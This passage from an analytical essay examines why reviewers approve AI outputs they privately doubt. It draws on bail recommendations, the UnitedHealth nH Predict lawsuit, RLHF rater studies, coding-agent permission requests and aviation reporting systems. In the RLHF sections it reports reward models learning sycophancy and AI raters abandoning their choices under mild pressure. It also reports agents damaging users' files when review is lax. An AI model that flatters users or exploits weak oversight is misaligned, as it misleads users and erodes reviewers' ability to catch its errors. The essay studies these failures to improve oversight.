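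In June 2011, judges also began receiving an explicit recommendation to be lenient, but only for defendants whose scores fell below a cut-off. Judges had already been seeing the scores, so the recommendation gave them no new information about a defendant's risk. Defendants on the other side of the cut-off got no recommendation, so Albright could use them as a comparison group to account for anything else that changed in Kentucky's courts that summer.

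The recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases. If judges had been lenient with 50 of every 100 such defendants before, they would be lenient with 65 to 70 after. Albright concludes that the pattern is consistent with recommendations making mistakes less damaging for judges. If a released defendant commits a crime, the judge can say that the official advice was to release. Albright called this "cover" in slides for an earlier version of the work.

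The natural experiment is good evidence that the recommendation itself changed decisions, but weaker evidence of why. Judges may have read the recommendation as a sign of what the state now considered normal, or followed it because it saved them from thinking about a close case. Either would produce the same rise in lenient decisions even if judges had no fear of blame.

Even if the recommendation influenced judges by giving them cover, they may not have been acting against their private views. A judge may have believed that a defendant could safely go home but feared the headlines if the release went wrong. The recommendation would then have removed a penalty and brought the recorded decision closer to the judge's private view. Another judge may have thought the defendant dangerous and released them anyway because the form recommended it. Bail records don't show which of these happened,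 and only the second judge resembles a reviewer who approves something they doubt.

The judges also used the cover unevenly. Albright's slides report that they departed from lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same risk. An issue brief from the American Constitution Society (2018) found that reforms built on risk tools in Kentucky and Virginia had little or no effect on how many people the two states locked up, and that judges varied greatly in how closely they followed the advice. Recommendations can change decisions in a large share of close cases and still barely change the total, if close cases are few or judges return to their old habits.

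The judges in Albright's study seem to expect protection from blame that Ozer and colleagues' survey respondents wouldn't give them. The judges may be worried about a different audience. Newspapers and election opponents look for a simple story, and "judge ignored the computer's warning" is simpler than a survey respondent's considered view. Or the judges may be wrong about the public. Expected penalties can change behaviour even if nobody would impose them, and the same may be true for the Polish counsellors who feared their supervisors and the freelancers in Almog's experiment who relied less on AI when an evaluator could see it.

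### Answerable for what?

In a 1998 study of how accountability affects people's use of automation, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had airline pilots fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Telling pilots that they would have to account for their performance made no significant difference. But pilots who said they *felt* accountable for how they used the automation checked it against other instruments more often and made fewer errors. That comparison is weaker than a randomised one, because conscientious pilots may both feel accountable and check more.

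In 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick ran another study, using a simulated flight task, and varied what participants would have to answer for. Those who expected to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of omission and commission. Accountability can therefore make people check a machine more carefully, at least in a laboratory, and does not necessarily push them towards agreement.

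In the inequality, accountability for accuracy raises both *A* and *B*, since approving an error and rejecting a sound output are both inaccurate. It also gives reviewers a reason to look harder, which moves *p* closer to 0 or 1 and makes the choice easier. Accountability for the number of cases closed instead raises *T* and rewards approvals, right or wrong, so enforcing it strictly can make reviews worse.

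Participants in these experiments used simple instruments that they could check against another gauge. A reviewer of AI-drafted decisions often has no such check and may do best to defer, so the old results probably apply best where reviewers can verify the AI's output.

### The target at naviHealth

The most detailed public claim that an employer punished staff for departing from an algorithm concerns nH Predict, a tool that estimates how long a patient will need in a nursing facility after leaving hospital. It does this by comparing the patient with about six million others. The tool belongs to naviHealth, which UnitedHealth Group bought in 2020. naviHealth manages such care for UnitedHealth's Medicare Advantage plans, which are private plans for older and disabled Americans.

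Patients and families are suing UnitedHealth in Minnesota. Their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) alleges that the company set targets to keep nursing stays within 1% of the predicted length, and that it disciplined and fired employees who deviated, whether or not the patient needed more care. These claims rest largely on an investigation by the news outlet STAT. *Denied by AI*, STAT's summary for the Online Journalism Awards, describes the 1% figure as an overall target and reports that employees who didn't keep almost exactly to the predictions risked losing their jobs.

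An overall target leaves a little room for individual patients. If one employee had to meet it alone for 100 patients with an average predicted stay of 17 days, the predictions would total 1,700 days, and the employee could exceed that by 17 days. That would allow 17 patients one more day each, or one patient 17 more days. If a patient needed another day after that, the employee would have to shorten someone else's stay or miss the target.

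If the allegation is true, the target worked like *C* in the inequality. An employee who allowed a patient more time would have moved further from the target, even if the patient needed it. Even an employee who was certain the AI was wrong would therefore have had a reason to go along with it.

UnitedHealth Group denies that the nH Predict tool decides coverage. In its fullest account, *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), the company says that about 2,000 care coordinators, who are nurses, therapists and other licensed professionals, can approve care but can't refuse it. When they can't establish that care is medically necessary, they pass the case to one of about 122 medical directors, who are doctors. According to the company, only these doctors refuse coverage, and they apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying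 on nH Predict. It also offered to produce documents showing that the doctors' pay doesn't depend on how many requests they refuse.

Both accounts could be partly true. The company acknowledges that coordinators use nH Predict to help schedule reviews of whether a patient should stay, though it says they set the schedule by their own clinical judgement. A coordinator under pressure to match the prediction might review a patient sooner, or refer a borderline case instead of approving more days. The algorithm could then influence which cases reached the doctor, and when, even if the doctor decided each one honestly. Evidence about the doctors' pay wouldn't settle whether anyone pressured the coordinators.

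*Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses and Production of Documents* (Riebel, Asp and colleagues, 2026) cites a Senate investigation which found that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 8.7% in 2019 to 22.7% in 2022. But naviHealth brought new staff and procedures as well as the nH Predict algorithm, so we can't tell how much of the increase was due to the algorithm, let alone to fear among the people using it.

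The widely repeated 90% error rate claimed for nH Predict is no better a measure of *p*. It is the share of challenged refusals that patients eventually got reversed (Potter, 2026, *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*). People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the rate among all refusals may be much lower. The complaint's 0.2% appeal rate comes from a study of a different kind of insurance. Potter reports that patients appealed about 12% of Medicare Advantage insurers' refusals of advance approval in 2023 and won more than 80% of those appeals. Those reversals show errors in roughly one refusal in ten across the industry, but they don't establish whether the rest were correct. Without a better estimate for nH Predict, nobody can tell how often coordinators who followed it were suppressing a sound doubt and how often they were reasonably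 deferring.

The personnel files might help show whether objections were punished, but UnitedHealth argued that disciplinary records were private and irrelevant. Magistrate judge Shannon Elkins declined to make the company hand over every employee's disciplinary record (US District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Order*, 9 March 2026). But she ordered it to produce documents, going back to November 2017, on the evaluation, pay and discipline of the coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations on care after hospital. She did not rule on whether the company had used nH Predict to decide coverage.

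The surviving claims, for breach of contract and of the related duty of good faith, depend on whether UnitedHealth kept its written promise that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. In May, *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to let them sue on behalf of all affected members, and set a target of around 6 December 2027 for the case to be ready for trial. On 1 September, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026) postponed one of the earlier deadlines by a month and asked both sides to propose extensions to the others, so those dates may slip.

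The files could show what happened to employees whose objections were right, which no experiment has yet measured. A researcher could find the coordinators who kept patients longer than predicted, select the cases where an appeal or a later return to hospital suggested that the patient had needed the time, and compare those coordinators' evaluations with those of colleagues who had similar patients. Worse evaluations for the coordinators who were right would be direct evidence of a penalty for correct objections. Good evaluations wouldn't rule out a penalty, because UnitedHealth told the court that managers' notes aren't part of its personnel records and that an informal reprimand may not appear in an employee's file.

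## What hidden doubts do to AI systems trained on human approval

A reviewer who approves a wrong refusal harms one claimant. If a developer trains the AI on that approval, the mistake can also affect what the AI writes for everyone else. The training uses only the recorded verdict, so the reviewer's private doubt can't correct the model.

### From clicks to a trained model

The standard way to train an AI system on human approval is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A language model writes two responses to the same prompt, and a reviewer, usually called a rater, picks the better one. The developer collects many thousands of these choices and uses them to train a second model, the reward model, which scores responses. The developer then adjusts the language model to produce responses that score well, while limiting how far it moves from its earlier behaviour.

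Most reward models use the Bradley-Terry formula, which turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

chance that a rater chooses A over B = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B)))

Here *r* is the score. If 75% of raters choose A, its score has to be about 1.1 higher than B's. If raters split evenly, the scores are equal.

When a reward model is trained on raters' choices between two responses, only the difference between the responses' scores affects how well it fits those choices. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) point out in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that adding the same number to every score would fit the choices equally well. The reward model therefore can't learn from a comparison that both responses are bad. A rater who thinks both are wrong and picks the better-written one leaves the same data as a rater who thinks both are excellent and picks the same one.

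### How a rater's doubt can drop out

Paying raters per comparison can discourage them from acting on a doubt, or from forming one. Suppose a contractor pays 50 cents per comparison. A rater who spends three minutes checking each pair earns $10 an hour, and one who guesses in 30 seconds earns $60.

Suppose a contractor pays raters a bonus whenever two of them agree. A rater who prefers B but expects 70% of colleagues to choose A can expect the bonus 70% of the time by choosing A and 30% by choosing B. As in Kuran's model, the payoff depends on what the rater expects others to say. Raters could then agree very often even if few of them believed what they entered.

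A form with no "neither" or "unsure" button can't record doubt even when raters are honest, because a rater who leans 51% towards one output makes the same click as one who is certain. If many people rated each pair of outputs, the split in their choices would reveal the uncertainty. But Wu (2026) notes in *Aligning to Illusions* that the standard method assumes one rater per pair is enough.

The forced choice is well documented. Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, which Wu used, has 160,800 training pairs, each with one "chosen" and one "rejected" response and no ties. Raters in Wu's own study also had to choose A or B. To take part, they needed an approval rate of at least 95% on the recruitment platform Prolific, which may make raters reluctant to annoy a customer. None of this shows that AI companies or their contractors pay for speed or agreement, so those two examples are only possibilities.

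### Raters who didn't object

Wu tested whether raters object when someone changes their choice. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of AI responses and explained half of their choices on a separate page. For four pairs, that page showed the response they had rejected, labeled as the one they had selected. Psychologists use the term "choice blindness" for the failure to notice such a swap.

Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9%. In 69 other cases they gave reasons that fitted the response they had chosen, and in 42 they gave reasons that fitted the one swapped in. The remaining 71 explanations, such as "Good response. I like it", were too vague to classify. One participant chose a response that explained the name "morning star" by reference to Venus, then praised the swapped-in response, which called Lucifer a planet, for its "specific and accurate information".

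By Wu's count, 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps, and nine described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards although they had never objected to it. Those nine may have noticed at the time and kept quiet, or they may have worked it out only when answering the questionnaire. Wu argues that the difference is irrelevant to training because the labels are the same either way. It would matter to a developer trying to get better labels, because raters who noticed the swap need an easy way to report it, while raters who missed it need to see both responses again.

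Participants let 91% of the swaps pass, which suggests that asking raters to confirm or explain their labels later would catch few errors. The figure is not an estimate of how many training labels are wrong, because nobody swaps choices in ordinary rating work and many professional platforms keep both responses on the screen.

Some developers use language models as raters instead. Wu calmly but falsely told 15 models that they had chosen the other response. Nine accepted this in at most 1.5% of cases, and the other six in 4% to 33%. But when Wu said the other response was much better and asked the models to reconsider, the median model switched 91% of the time (based on 13 of them). AI raters can therefore keep track of their choices better than people do and still abandon them under very mild pressure.

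### Labels flipped at random

In a separate experiment without human participants, Wu trained two reward models on the HH-RLHF data after swapping "chosen" and "rejected" in a random share of the pairs. The models had 86 million and 2 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), both small by current standards.

The strength of the reward signal, measured as the average score gap between preferred and rejected responses, halved in the smaller model when 16.3% of labels were wrong and in the larger one when 32.6% were. Pairwise accuracy, the usual quality measure, barely changed, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would probably not notice the weaker signal. Pairwise accuracy is the share of unseen pairs in which the reward model gives the human-preferred response the higher score. In the smaller model, it fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels flipped, 2.5 points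 with 20% and 4.5 points with 30%.

Random label flips shrink the gap between two scores long before they reverse the ranking, which partly explains why accuracy holds up. The protection is only partial, since the model trained with 10% of labels flipped ranked about 11% of test pairs differently from the model trained on the original labels.

Wu then used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, and scored the picks with a reward model trained on the original labels. When half of the labels were flipped, the picks were inevitably no better than random ones, because flipping half the labels at random removes all information about which response was preferred. But the model trained on those flipped labels gave its own picks higher and higher scores as it got more responses to choose from, so a developer relying on its scores would have seen what looked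 like steady improvement. That model also tended to prefer longer responses.

Flipping the labels on the 30% of pairs with the closest scores nearly destroyed the signal, while flipping the 30% with the clearest winners left it largely intact. If hidden doubts mostly concern close calls, as seems likely, the figures for random flips understate the damage.

### Doubts hidden in one direction

Wu's flips never favoured one kind of response. The reward models became less confident overall, but they didn't become confident in wrong answers. Hidden doubts could affect reward models differently, because raters under the same pressure tend to hide the same doubts.

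Suppose 100 raters compare a correct but hesitant response with a confident wrong one, and 60 privately prefer the correct one. If every rater misclicks 20% of the time, the correct response gets 48 votes from those 60 raters and 8 from the other 40, so it still wins with 56. Now suppose nobody misclicks, but 20% of the 60 choose the confident response because they think the customer wants it. The correct response gets 48 votes and loses, although only 12 labels are false, compared with 20 in the first case.

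Training then magnifies the difference. In the idealised model that Shapira and colleagues use, the probability of a response after training is proportional to its probability before training multiplied by *e*^(*βr*), where *β* is the strength of the training. The table assumes that the language model gives the two responses equally often before training.

| What raters do | Votes for the correct response | Wrong responses after training, *β* = 10 | Wrong responses after training, *β* = 20 |
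|---|---|---|---|
| Report their private view | 60 | 1.7% | 0.03% |
| Misclick 20% of the time | 56 | 8.2% | 0.8% |
| Hide 20% of doubts about the wrong response | 48 | 69% | 83% |

Stronger training nearly eliminates the effect of the misclicks but worsens the effect of the hidden doubts. With misclicks, the developer needs nearly three times as many comparisons to be equally sure which response raters prefer, but eventually gets the right answer. Collecting more comparisons doesn't help with hidden doubts, because it only makes the developer more confident in the wrong answer.

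Random errors can't reverse a majority unless raters are wrong more than half the time. But if 60% of raters doubt an output, hidden doubts can reverse that majority once more than one in six of the doubters endorse the output anyway. A 90% majority is much harder to reverse, since more than 44% of the doubters would have to do so.

Shapira and colleagues tested a one-directional bias of this kind, though not one known to come from hidden doubts. They studied sycophancy, a model's tendency to endorse a user's beliefs even when they are false. For factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. The agreeing responses scored higher on average for 30% to 40% of the prompts. When the researchers selected the highest-scoring of several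 responses, increasing the number of candidates made the selected response more sycophantic on those prompts and less sycophantic on the others.

There is good evidence that reward models can favour a particular kind of wrong answer, and that optimising against them makes such answers more common. The source of the bias is less certain. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) summarises earlier work in which people were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's views. Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons. Raters may choose the more supportive response even when they don't share the user's belief, which would be close to hiding a doubt. Or they may share the misconception and have no doubt to hide. The researchers had no data on raters' private views, so the claim that hidden doubts cause some of this bias in real training data is an inference.

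### Checking an AI's answer with the AI's help

Verdicts can also lean towards the AI when everyone reports what they believe. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) recruited 106 British freelancers to answer 48 two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, participants estimated the chance that each answer was right, saw GPT-4's answer and reasoning, researched the question online for about 20 minutes, and gave a final estimate. They knew that the AI was usually but not always right. It answered 75% of the questions correctly.

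Half of the participants also received a list of points to research, which the same AI had written to help them check its answer. They got 73% of the questions right and the others got 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. Both groups would have done slightly better by copying the AI's answers.

The research made participants more confident in the AI's answers even when the answers were wrong, though the increase was smaller than when they were right. Many took it as support when they found nothing that contradicted the AI. One wrote that there was "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" and concluded that it must be correct. The AI's checklist was also mediocre. Experts thought only 39% of its suggestions on the wrongly answered questions would lead a non-expert towards the truth.

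In the extended version, *Confirmation bias* (2025), everyone earned $17.50 per question. The second wave of 39 participants could also earn $15 for each correct answer, but they too became more confident in the AI's wrong answers. Another ten people did the research without seeing any AI answer and also got 73% right, but their scores varied much more. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people who had seen the AI's answers. With so few people, this is only a hint that the AI's answer held some good researchers back.

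If a developer trained a model on verdicts like these, the model would earn approval for many of its mistakes. Recchia and colleagues didn't test this, and their participants were laypeople checking an old model on subjects they didn't know. But the study shows that a developer can't assume careful, well-paid raters make only random errors. The automation bias described earlier may lead them to repeat the AI's errors.

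### What an approved command teaches

Approvals of a coding agent's commands could also become training data. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a proposed system, Hedwig, that uses developers' decisions to learn when an agent should ask for further input. If developers approve requests because they are tired, such a system could treat the approvals as evidence that they don't want to be asked.

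Developers' own figures give some reason to worry about this. Anthropic reported in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that users accepted 93% of permission requests, and in August 2026 it reported 97%. The rise could mean that the commands improved or that users became less careful. When Anthropic planted a dangerous command in a test, people refused it about 17% of the time early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Users also start a quarter of interactive sessions in a mode that skips permission requests altogether.

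Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. In the survey, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default (people could choose more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time, and 62.6% had doubted whether agents were doing what they claimed. This is the closest evidence of doubt among people who approve agents' actions, but the doubt was about agents in general, and the survey doesn't show how often someone approved a particular command while doubting it.

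Reviewers sometimes can't tie a doubt to anything specific, because the approval request doesn't show what the command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming users' files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the request was uninformative. The command "python3 setup.py", for instance, looks routine but runs whatever the script contains.

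Labeling every approved command as one the user wanted would therefore be a mistake. In Anthropic's test, doing so would usually have marked a plainly dangerous command as wanted. Anthropic's figures don't show that it trains models on these clicks, so the harm to training is again only a possibility. Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems not treat repeated approvals as stable preferences.

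### Code that nobody understands

Approved code can affect later AI systems even if nobody uses the approval as a training label. When an AI writes part of the software that trains its successor, an error that a reviewer misses or lets through may end up in the new model, and removing it may require retraining the model. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield report in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all say AI writes at least 75% of their new code.

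They also measured how closely people review code in public AI projects from 224 organisations. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, reviewers' comments per line fell to 36% of the earlier rate for changes with detectable AI use, and to 46% for changes without it. Throughout that period, about 80% of the changes without detectable AI use still got a human review, so a manager who counted only reviews would have missed the decline.

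Reviewers weren't necessarily working less. The typical regular contributor was submitting 183% more code, or 2.8 times as much, so even at 46% of the old rate per line, reviewers would have written about 1.3 times as many comments in total. This estimate is rough because the two figures cover different sets of changes, but it fits the capacity argument that reviewers are spreading their attention over more material.

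Bodkin and colleagues propose testing whether the people responsible for such code understand it. In a comprehension audit, independent experts pick an experiment or a piece of software at an AI company and study it. At short notice, they then ask the people who directed and accepted the work to explain what it does, why they designed it that way and how it fails. The meeting lasts perhaps 90 minutes, and the contributors can't use AI to produce their answers. They don't have to explain why a trained model behaves as it does, which nobody can fully do. At least one of them must be able to answer questions on each important aspect, and the auditors look for evidence that the contributors understood the work when they approved it.

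A team can pass, pass with conditions or fail. After a failure, the company has to pause the release of any system that depends on the work until the team fixes the gap. After repeated failures, the whole unit can lose its authority to release anything. Individuals face no discipline, partly so that they have less reason to bluff.

The auditors would check only a sample. If teams failed to understand a quarter of their work, 17 random audits would have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If the share were 5%, the auditors would need 90 audits for the same chance. No company has tried the idea yet. Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that the grading rules are immature and that auditors who depend on a company for access may be lenient.

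A comprehension audit is meant to find reviewers who approved something they didn't understand, so it is less suited to finding hidden doubts. An engineer who understood a change but approved it to meet a deadline, despite thinking it unsafe, could answer every technical question and pass, unless the auditors also asked whether the engineer had wanted to approve it.

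## Which changes to review bring doubts into the open?

An engineer who approves a change to meet a deadline, despite thinking it unsafe, needs a way to voice that doubt with milder consequences than missing the deadline. Such a way won't help an engineer who never looked closely enough to have a doubt. Designers have proposed changes to review for both kinds of engineer, many of them borrowed from aviation, medicine and car factories. Most of the outcome data also come from those fields, where people were checking other people or simple machines.

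### Judging before seeing the AI

If doubts fail to form because reviewers see the AI's answer too early, the obvious remedy is to hide it at first. For example, a benefits reviewer would read the file, enter "grant", and only then see that the AI had drafted a refusal. The log would record the disagreement even if the reviewer then approved the refusal. The newsletter writer behavioralengineer, in *Human in the loop needs attention in the loop*, suggests that programmers note a likely verdict, a main risk or an open question before they read an AI agent's comments on a piece of code. The writer helped make this change in a real review process and found that it took little effort, but gives no figures on whether it worked.

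Experiments that ask people to judge a case before seeing the AI's answer give mixed results. In a 2021 study by Zana Buçinca and colleagues, people accepted fewer wrong suggestions from an AI when they had to answer first, wait for the suggestion or ask for it than when it simply appeared with an explanation. They also liked those designs least. In 2022 Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays. Those who gave a provisional answer first agreed with the AI less often, whether or not it was right, and were less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. In the heart-sound trial, judging first didn't help. Judging first seems to make people more independent of the AI without reliably making them better at telling when it is wrong.

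Judging first also uses up much of the time that the AI saves. If reading a file takes five minutes, a reviewer with 200 drafts would need nearly 17 hours. An office could instead hide the AI's draft in 20 random cases a day, which takes 100 minutes, and use them to estimate how often its reviewers would disagree with the AI if they judged without seeing its draft. A reviewer in a hurry can defeat even this check by entering whatever the AI usually recommends. And if a supervisor can see both verdicts, reviewers may stick to the first one to avoid looking unsure, as the freelancers in Almog's experiment seem to have done.

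### A second reviewer who can't see the first verdict

Berger and colleagues tested a tiebreaker procedure in which the second person decides without seeing the AI's answer. Its advantage over ordinary AI advice was 8 percentage points for the least accurate third of people and 1.9 points for the most accurate third. The least accurate people did 17 points better than with AI advice when the tiebreaker was highly accurate, but about a point worse when the tiebreaker was as weak as they were. Berger and colleagues therefore suggest saving scarce experts for the disputed cases.

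Many organisations want reviewers to catch the AI's errors, and the procedure is worse at this than ordinary advice. When the AI was wrong, the procedure was about 12 points less accurate, because tiebreakers often made the same mistake as the AI. When the AI was right, the procedure was about 10 points more accurate. The AI was right 77% of the time, so in every 100 cases people using the procedure accepted about eight more correct AI answers and nearly three more wrong ones than people given ordinary advice. An office that considers accepting an AI error more than about three times as harmful as rejecting a correct answer would do better with ordinary advice.

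English breast screening provides data on hiding the first verdict, though only between human readers. Two readers examine each woman's scans, and some centres hide the first reader's decision from the second. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) compared the two arrangements using records of 1.1 million women at 43 centres. When the first reader wanted more tests for a woman attending her first screening, the second reader agreed 74.7% of the time if they could see that decision and 69.8% if they couldn't. When the first reader had found nothing wrong, the second reader asked for tests about 2.3% of the time in both arrangements. Second readers were therefore swayed by a colleague's request for more tests but not by a colleague's decision that nothing was wrong, perhaps because they most fear missing a cancer.

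In this screening programme, a disagreement sends the case to arbitration, so a second reader who follows the first prevents a useful discussion. When the second reader couldn't see the first reader's decision, 22.1% of the women called back had cancer, compared with 20.6% when the decision was visible, but the number of cancers found didn't clearly change. Part of the difference probably comes from the centres themselves, which hadn't adopted the arrangement at random. First readers also called back fewer women at centres that hid their decision, and hiding it from the second reader can't explain that.

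Cooper and colleagues cite a Dutch study, without arbitration, in which independent pairs detected 83% of cancers and pairs who weren't independent detected 76%. The independent pairs also ordered more biopsies that turned out to be benign. Among the 99,013 screens in *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, adding an independent second reader raised the number of cancers found from 616 to 698, and the number of false alarms from 2,312 to 2,842. That is between six and seven more false alarms for each additional cancer found. (Radiologists may have a further reason to welcome an independent reading, since mock jurors were more lenient towards one who had read the scan before seeing the AI's result.)

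Adding a reviewer can also make each one less careful. behavioralengineer cites a monitoring experiment in which pairs who got no individual feedback caught fewer of a machine's failures than people working alone. An office with two reviewers per case therefore has to measure separately what each one catches.

### Approving with a doubt attached

A reviewer who has doubts but reasonably defers to the AI won't want to reject its output, so the record should have a separate place for those doubts. The simplest way to do this is to ask reviewers, when they approve an output, how likely it is to be wrong. The approval still takes effect, and the answer helps someone decide which outputs to recheck.

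In the thousand cases used earlier to defend deference, the reviewer disagreed with the AI 230 times, and the AI was wrong in 40 of those cases. Suppose the reviewer had marked 50 of the disagreements as strong doubts, and the AI was wrong in 25 of those 50. An office with time for 50 rechecks would find 25 errors by rechecking the strong doubts, about nine by picking disagreements at random, and two or three by picking at random from all thousand cases. Recording how strong each doubt is would also help with the three reviewers who were each right to defer but whose combined doubt was probably correct. The system could combine their doubts and hold the output back.

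Radiologists already have a standard way to report how much doubt they have. BI-RADS, the American reporting standard for breast imaging, lets them classify a finding as "probably benign", which means the chance of cancer is at most 2%. The usual response is another scan in about six months rather than a biopsy.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) includes an exploratory analysis of 206 cases in which 27 people first disagreed with an AI. People who were more confident in their first answer were less likely to switch to the AI's, whether or not the AI was right. With so few people this is only suggestive, but it suggests that a reviewer who abandons a confident first answer is doing something unusual, so the case may deserve another look.

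An office could reward honest grades with the Brier score, which meteorologists use to judge forecasts. The reviewer's penalty is (*q* − *o*)², where *q* is the chance of an error that the reviewer entered, and *o* is 1 if the output was wrong and 0 if it was right. A reviewer who privately puts the chance at 30% can expect a penalty of

0.3 × (1 − *q*)² + 0.7 × *q*²

That comes to 0.30 if the reviewer enters 0%, 0.25 if they enter 50%, and 0.21 if they enter 30%, so the reviewer does best by answering honestly. The office can calculate the score only for outputs whose correct answer it later learns.

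Lawyers may like this design less, because a file marked "approved, 30% chance of error" looks bad when a claimant sues. Reviewers who foresee this may enter zero or a cautious 10% every time. The office would have to treat a recorded doubt as part of good work. It would also need someone with time to act on the doubts, because reviewers who see nothing happen will soon stop recording them.

### Making an objection as easy as an approval

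If reviewers hide doubts because objecting is a nuisance, the office can make it easier. Suppose a reviewer approves 180 drafts a day and doubts another 20, and each objection takes five minutes to write up. Objecting to all 20 takes 100 minutes. If the reviewer could send each doubtful draft to a colleague with one click, in 30 seconds, all 20 would take ten minutes. The office could also equalise the effort by making approvals slower, but adding 30 seconds to each of the 180 approvals would add 90 minutes, mostly on drafts that nobody doubts.

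Many offices ask for a written reason only when a reviewer overrides the AI, as the Polish job centres did. The ICO's *Human review* guidance tells organisations to log overrides "including the reasons why", and doesn't ask for reasons for approvals in the same way. A medical trial suggests that requiring a reason for only one choice can make people choose it less often. Daniella Meeker and colleagues (2016) had some American doctors type a justification, visible in the patient's record, only when they prescribed antibiotics for an infection that antibiotics don't help. These prescriptions fell from 23% of visits to 5% among doctors with the requirement, and from 24% to 13% among doctors without it.

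The trial required a reason for a choice that its designers wanted to discourage because it was nearly always wrong. An office that requires reasons only when reviewers override the AI probably discourages overrides, including correct ones.

Asking reviewers to explain every verdict would remove this bias and might make them look for evidence before they agree. Kasneci and Kasneci recommend that people justify important decisions in their own words. But reviewers can paste a stock phrase or have an AI write the explanation, and participants in Wu's experiment readily gave reasons for responses they hadn't chosen. A reviewer who endorses an output despite privately disagreeing would also have to invent a reason.

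A better question might be "What is the strongest reason to think this output is wrong?" In 1984, Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston found that asking people to consider the opposite of what they believed reduced bias in how they judged evidence, while asking them to be fair and unbiased did little. A reviewer who already has a doubt can answer the question truthfully and still approve the output, while one who doesn't has to look for a reason. But reviewers who see fifty drafts a day will probably start giving stock answers to this question too.

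### Reports that nobody can use against the reporter

None of these designs gives reviewers a safe way to report that the tool as a whole is unreliable or that they regret an earlier approval. People in aviation have worked with such reports for half a century.

In December 1974 a TWA flight approaching Dulles airport hit a mountain after its pilots and air traffic control misunderstood each other, and all 92 people on board died. According to NASA (2021), a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain six weeks earlier after an identical misunderstanding. That crew told its company but had no way to warn other airlines. Since 1976, American pilots, controllers and mechanics have been able to send confidential reports to NASA. The aviation regulator, the FAA, pays for the system but doesn't run it. As AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* explains, the FAA recognised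 that people wouldn't trust a reporting system run by the agency that punishes them.

Reporters also get some protection from penalties, under conditions that NASA lists. These include sending the report within ten days and having no violation on record from the previous five years. NASA received more than 106,000 reports in 2023 and says the system has never exposed a reporter's identity.

Incident reporting can fall when confidentiality fails, as it did in Denmark. In 1997 a freedom-of-information law forced the Danish aviation authority to reveal what was in its incident reports. By 1998 the number of reports had halved compared with 1996, according to the Civil Aviation Administration, Denmark (2007). In 2001 the Danish parliament made reporting compulsory, confidential and free of punishment. Breaking a reporter's confidentiality is an offence, according to SKYbrary's *Flight Safety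 Reporting in Denmark*. Peter Nørbjerg, who ran incident investigation at the Danish air traffic control company, counted 980 reports from controllers in the first year, up from 15 the year before.

Reporting had also become a legal duty, so candour doesn't explain all of that increase. The number of reports also doesn't show that flying became safer. ACSF's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2026), which analyses voluntary reports from business aviation, concludes that the reports show where risk is concentrated but can't yet measure how much it has changed. Even in a field with this tradition, a Eurocontrol official quoted by FlightGlobal guessed that more than ten air traffic incidents went unreported for every one that controllers reported.

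If AI review copied the pilots' reporting system, a reviewer who doubts a refusal letter might approve it and file a protected report to avoid blame, instead of stopping the letter. Pilots don't usually face this choice because they tend to report a mistake after the danger has passed. An office could prevent this by protecting reports about the tool or about past approvals, and by holding a letter back if a report about it arrives in time. Confidentiality is also hard to keep in a team of four, where everyone can guess who complained.

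### Authority to stop the line

A reviewer whose objections change nothing needs the power to change the outcome more than protection for speaking up. In Toyota's factories, any assembly worker who sees a problem can pull a cord to call a team leader. The line stops only if the two can't solve the problem before the car reaches the end of the work station. A 1992 Harvard Business School case by Kazuhiro Mishina on Toyota's plant in Kentucky reports that a worker typically pulled the cord about a dozen times a shift, and that about one of those pulls stopped the line.

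Pulling the cord is therefore mostly an easy way to get quick help, and a worker doesn't have to be sure before doing it. In 1984 Toyota and General Motors reopened a troubled GM factory in California using Toyota's methods, including the cord, with many of the same workers. A few years later its cars had about a third as many assembly defects as those from a conventional GM plant in Massachusetts. But Toyota had also changed the training, the teams, the suppliers and the way managers behaved, so it's unclear how much of the difference came from the cord.

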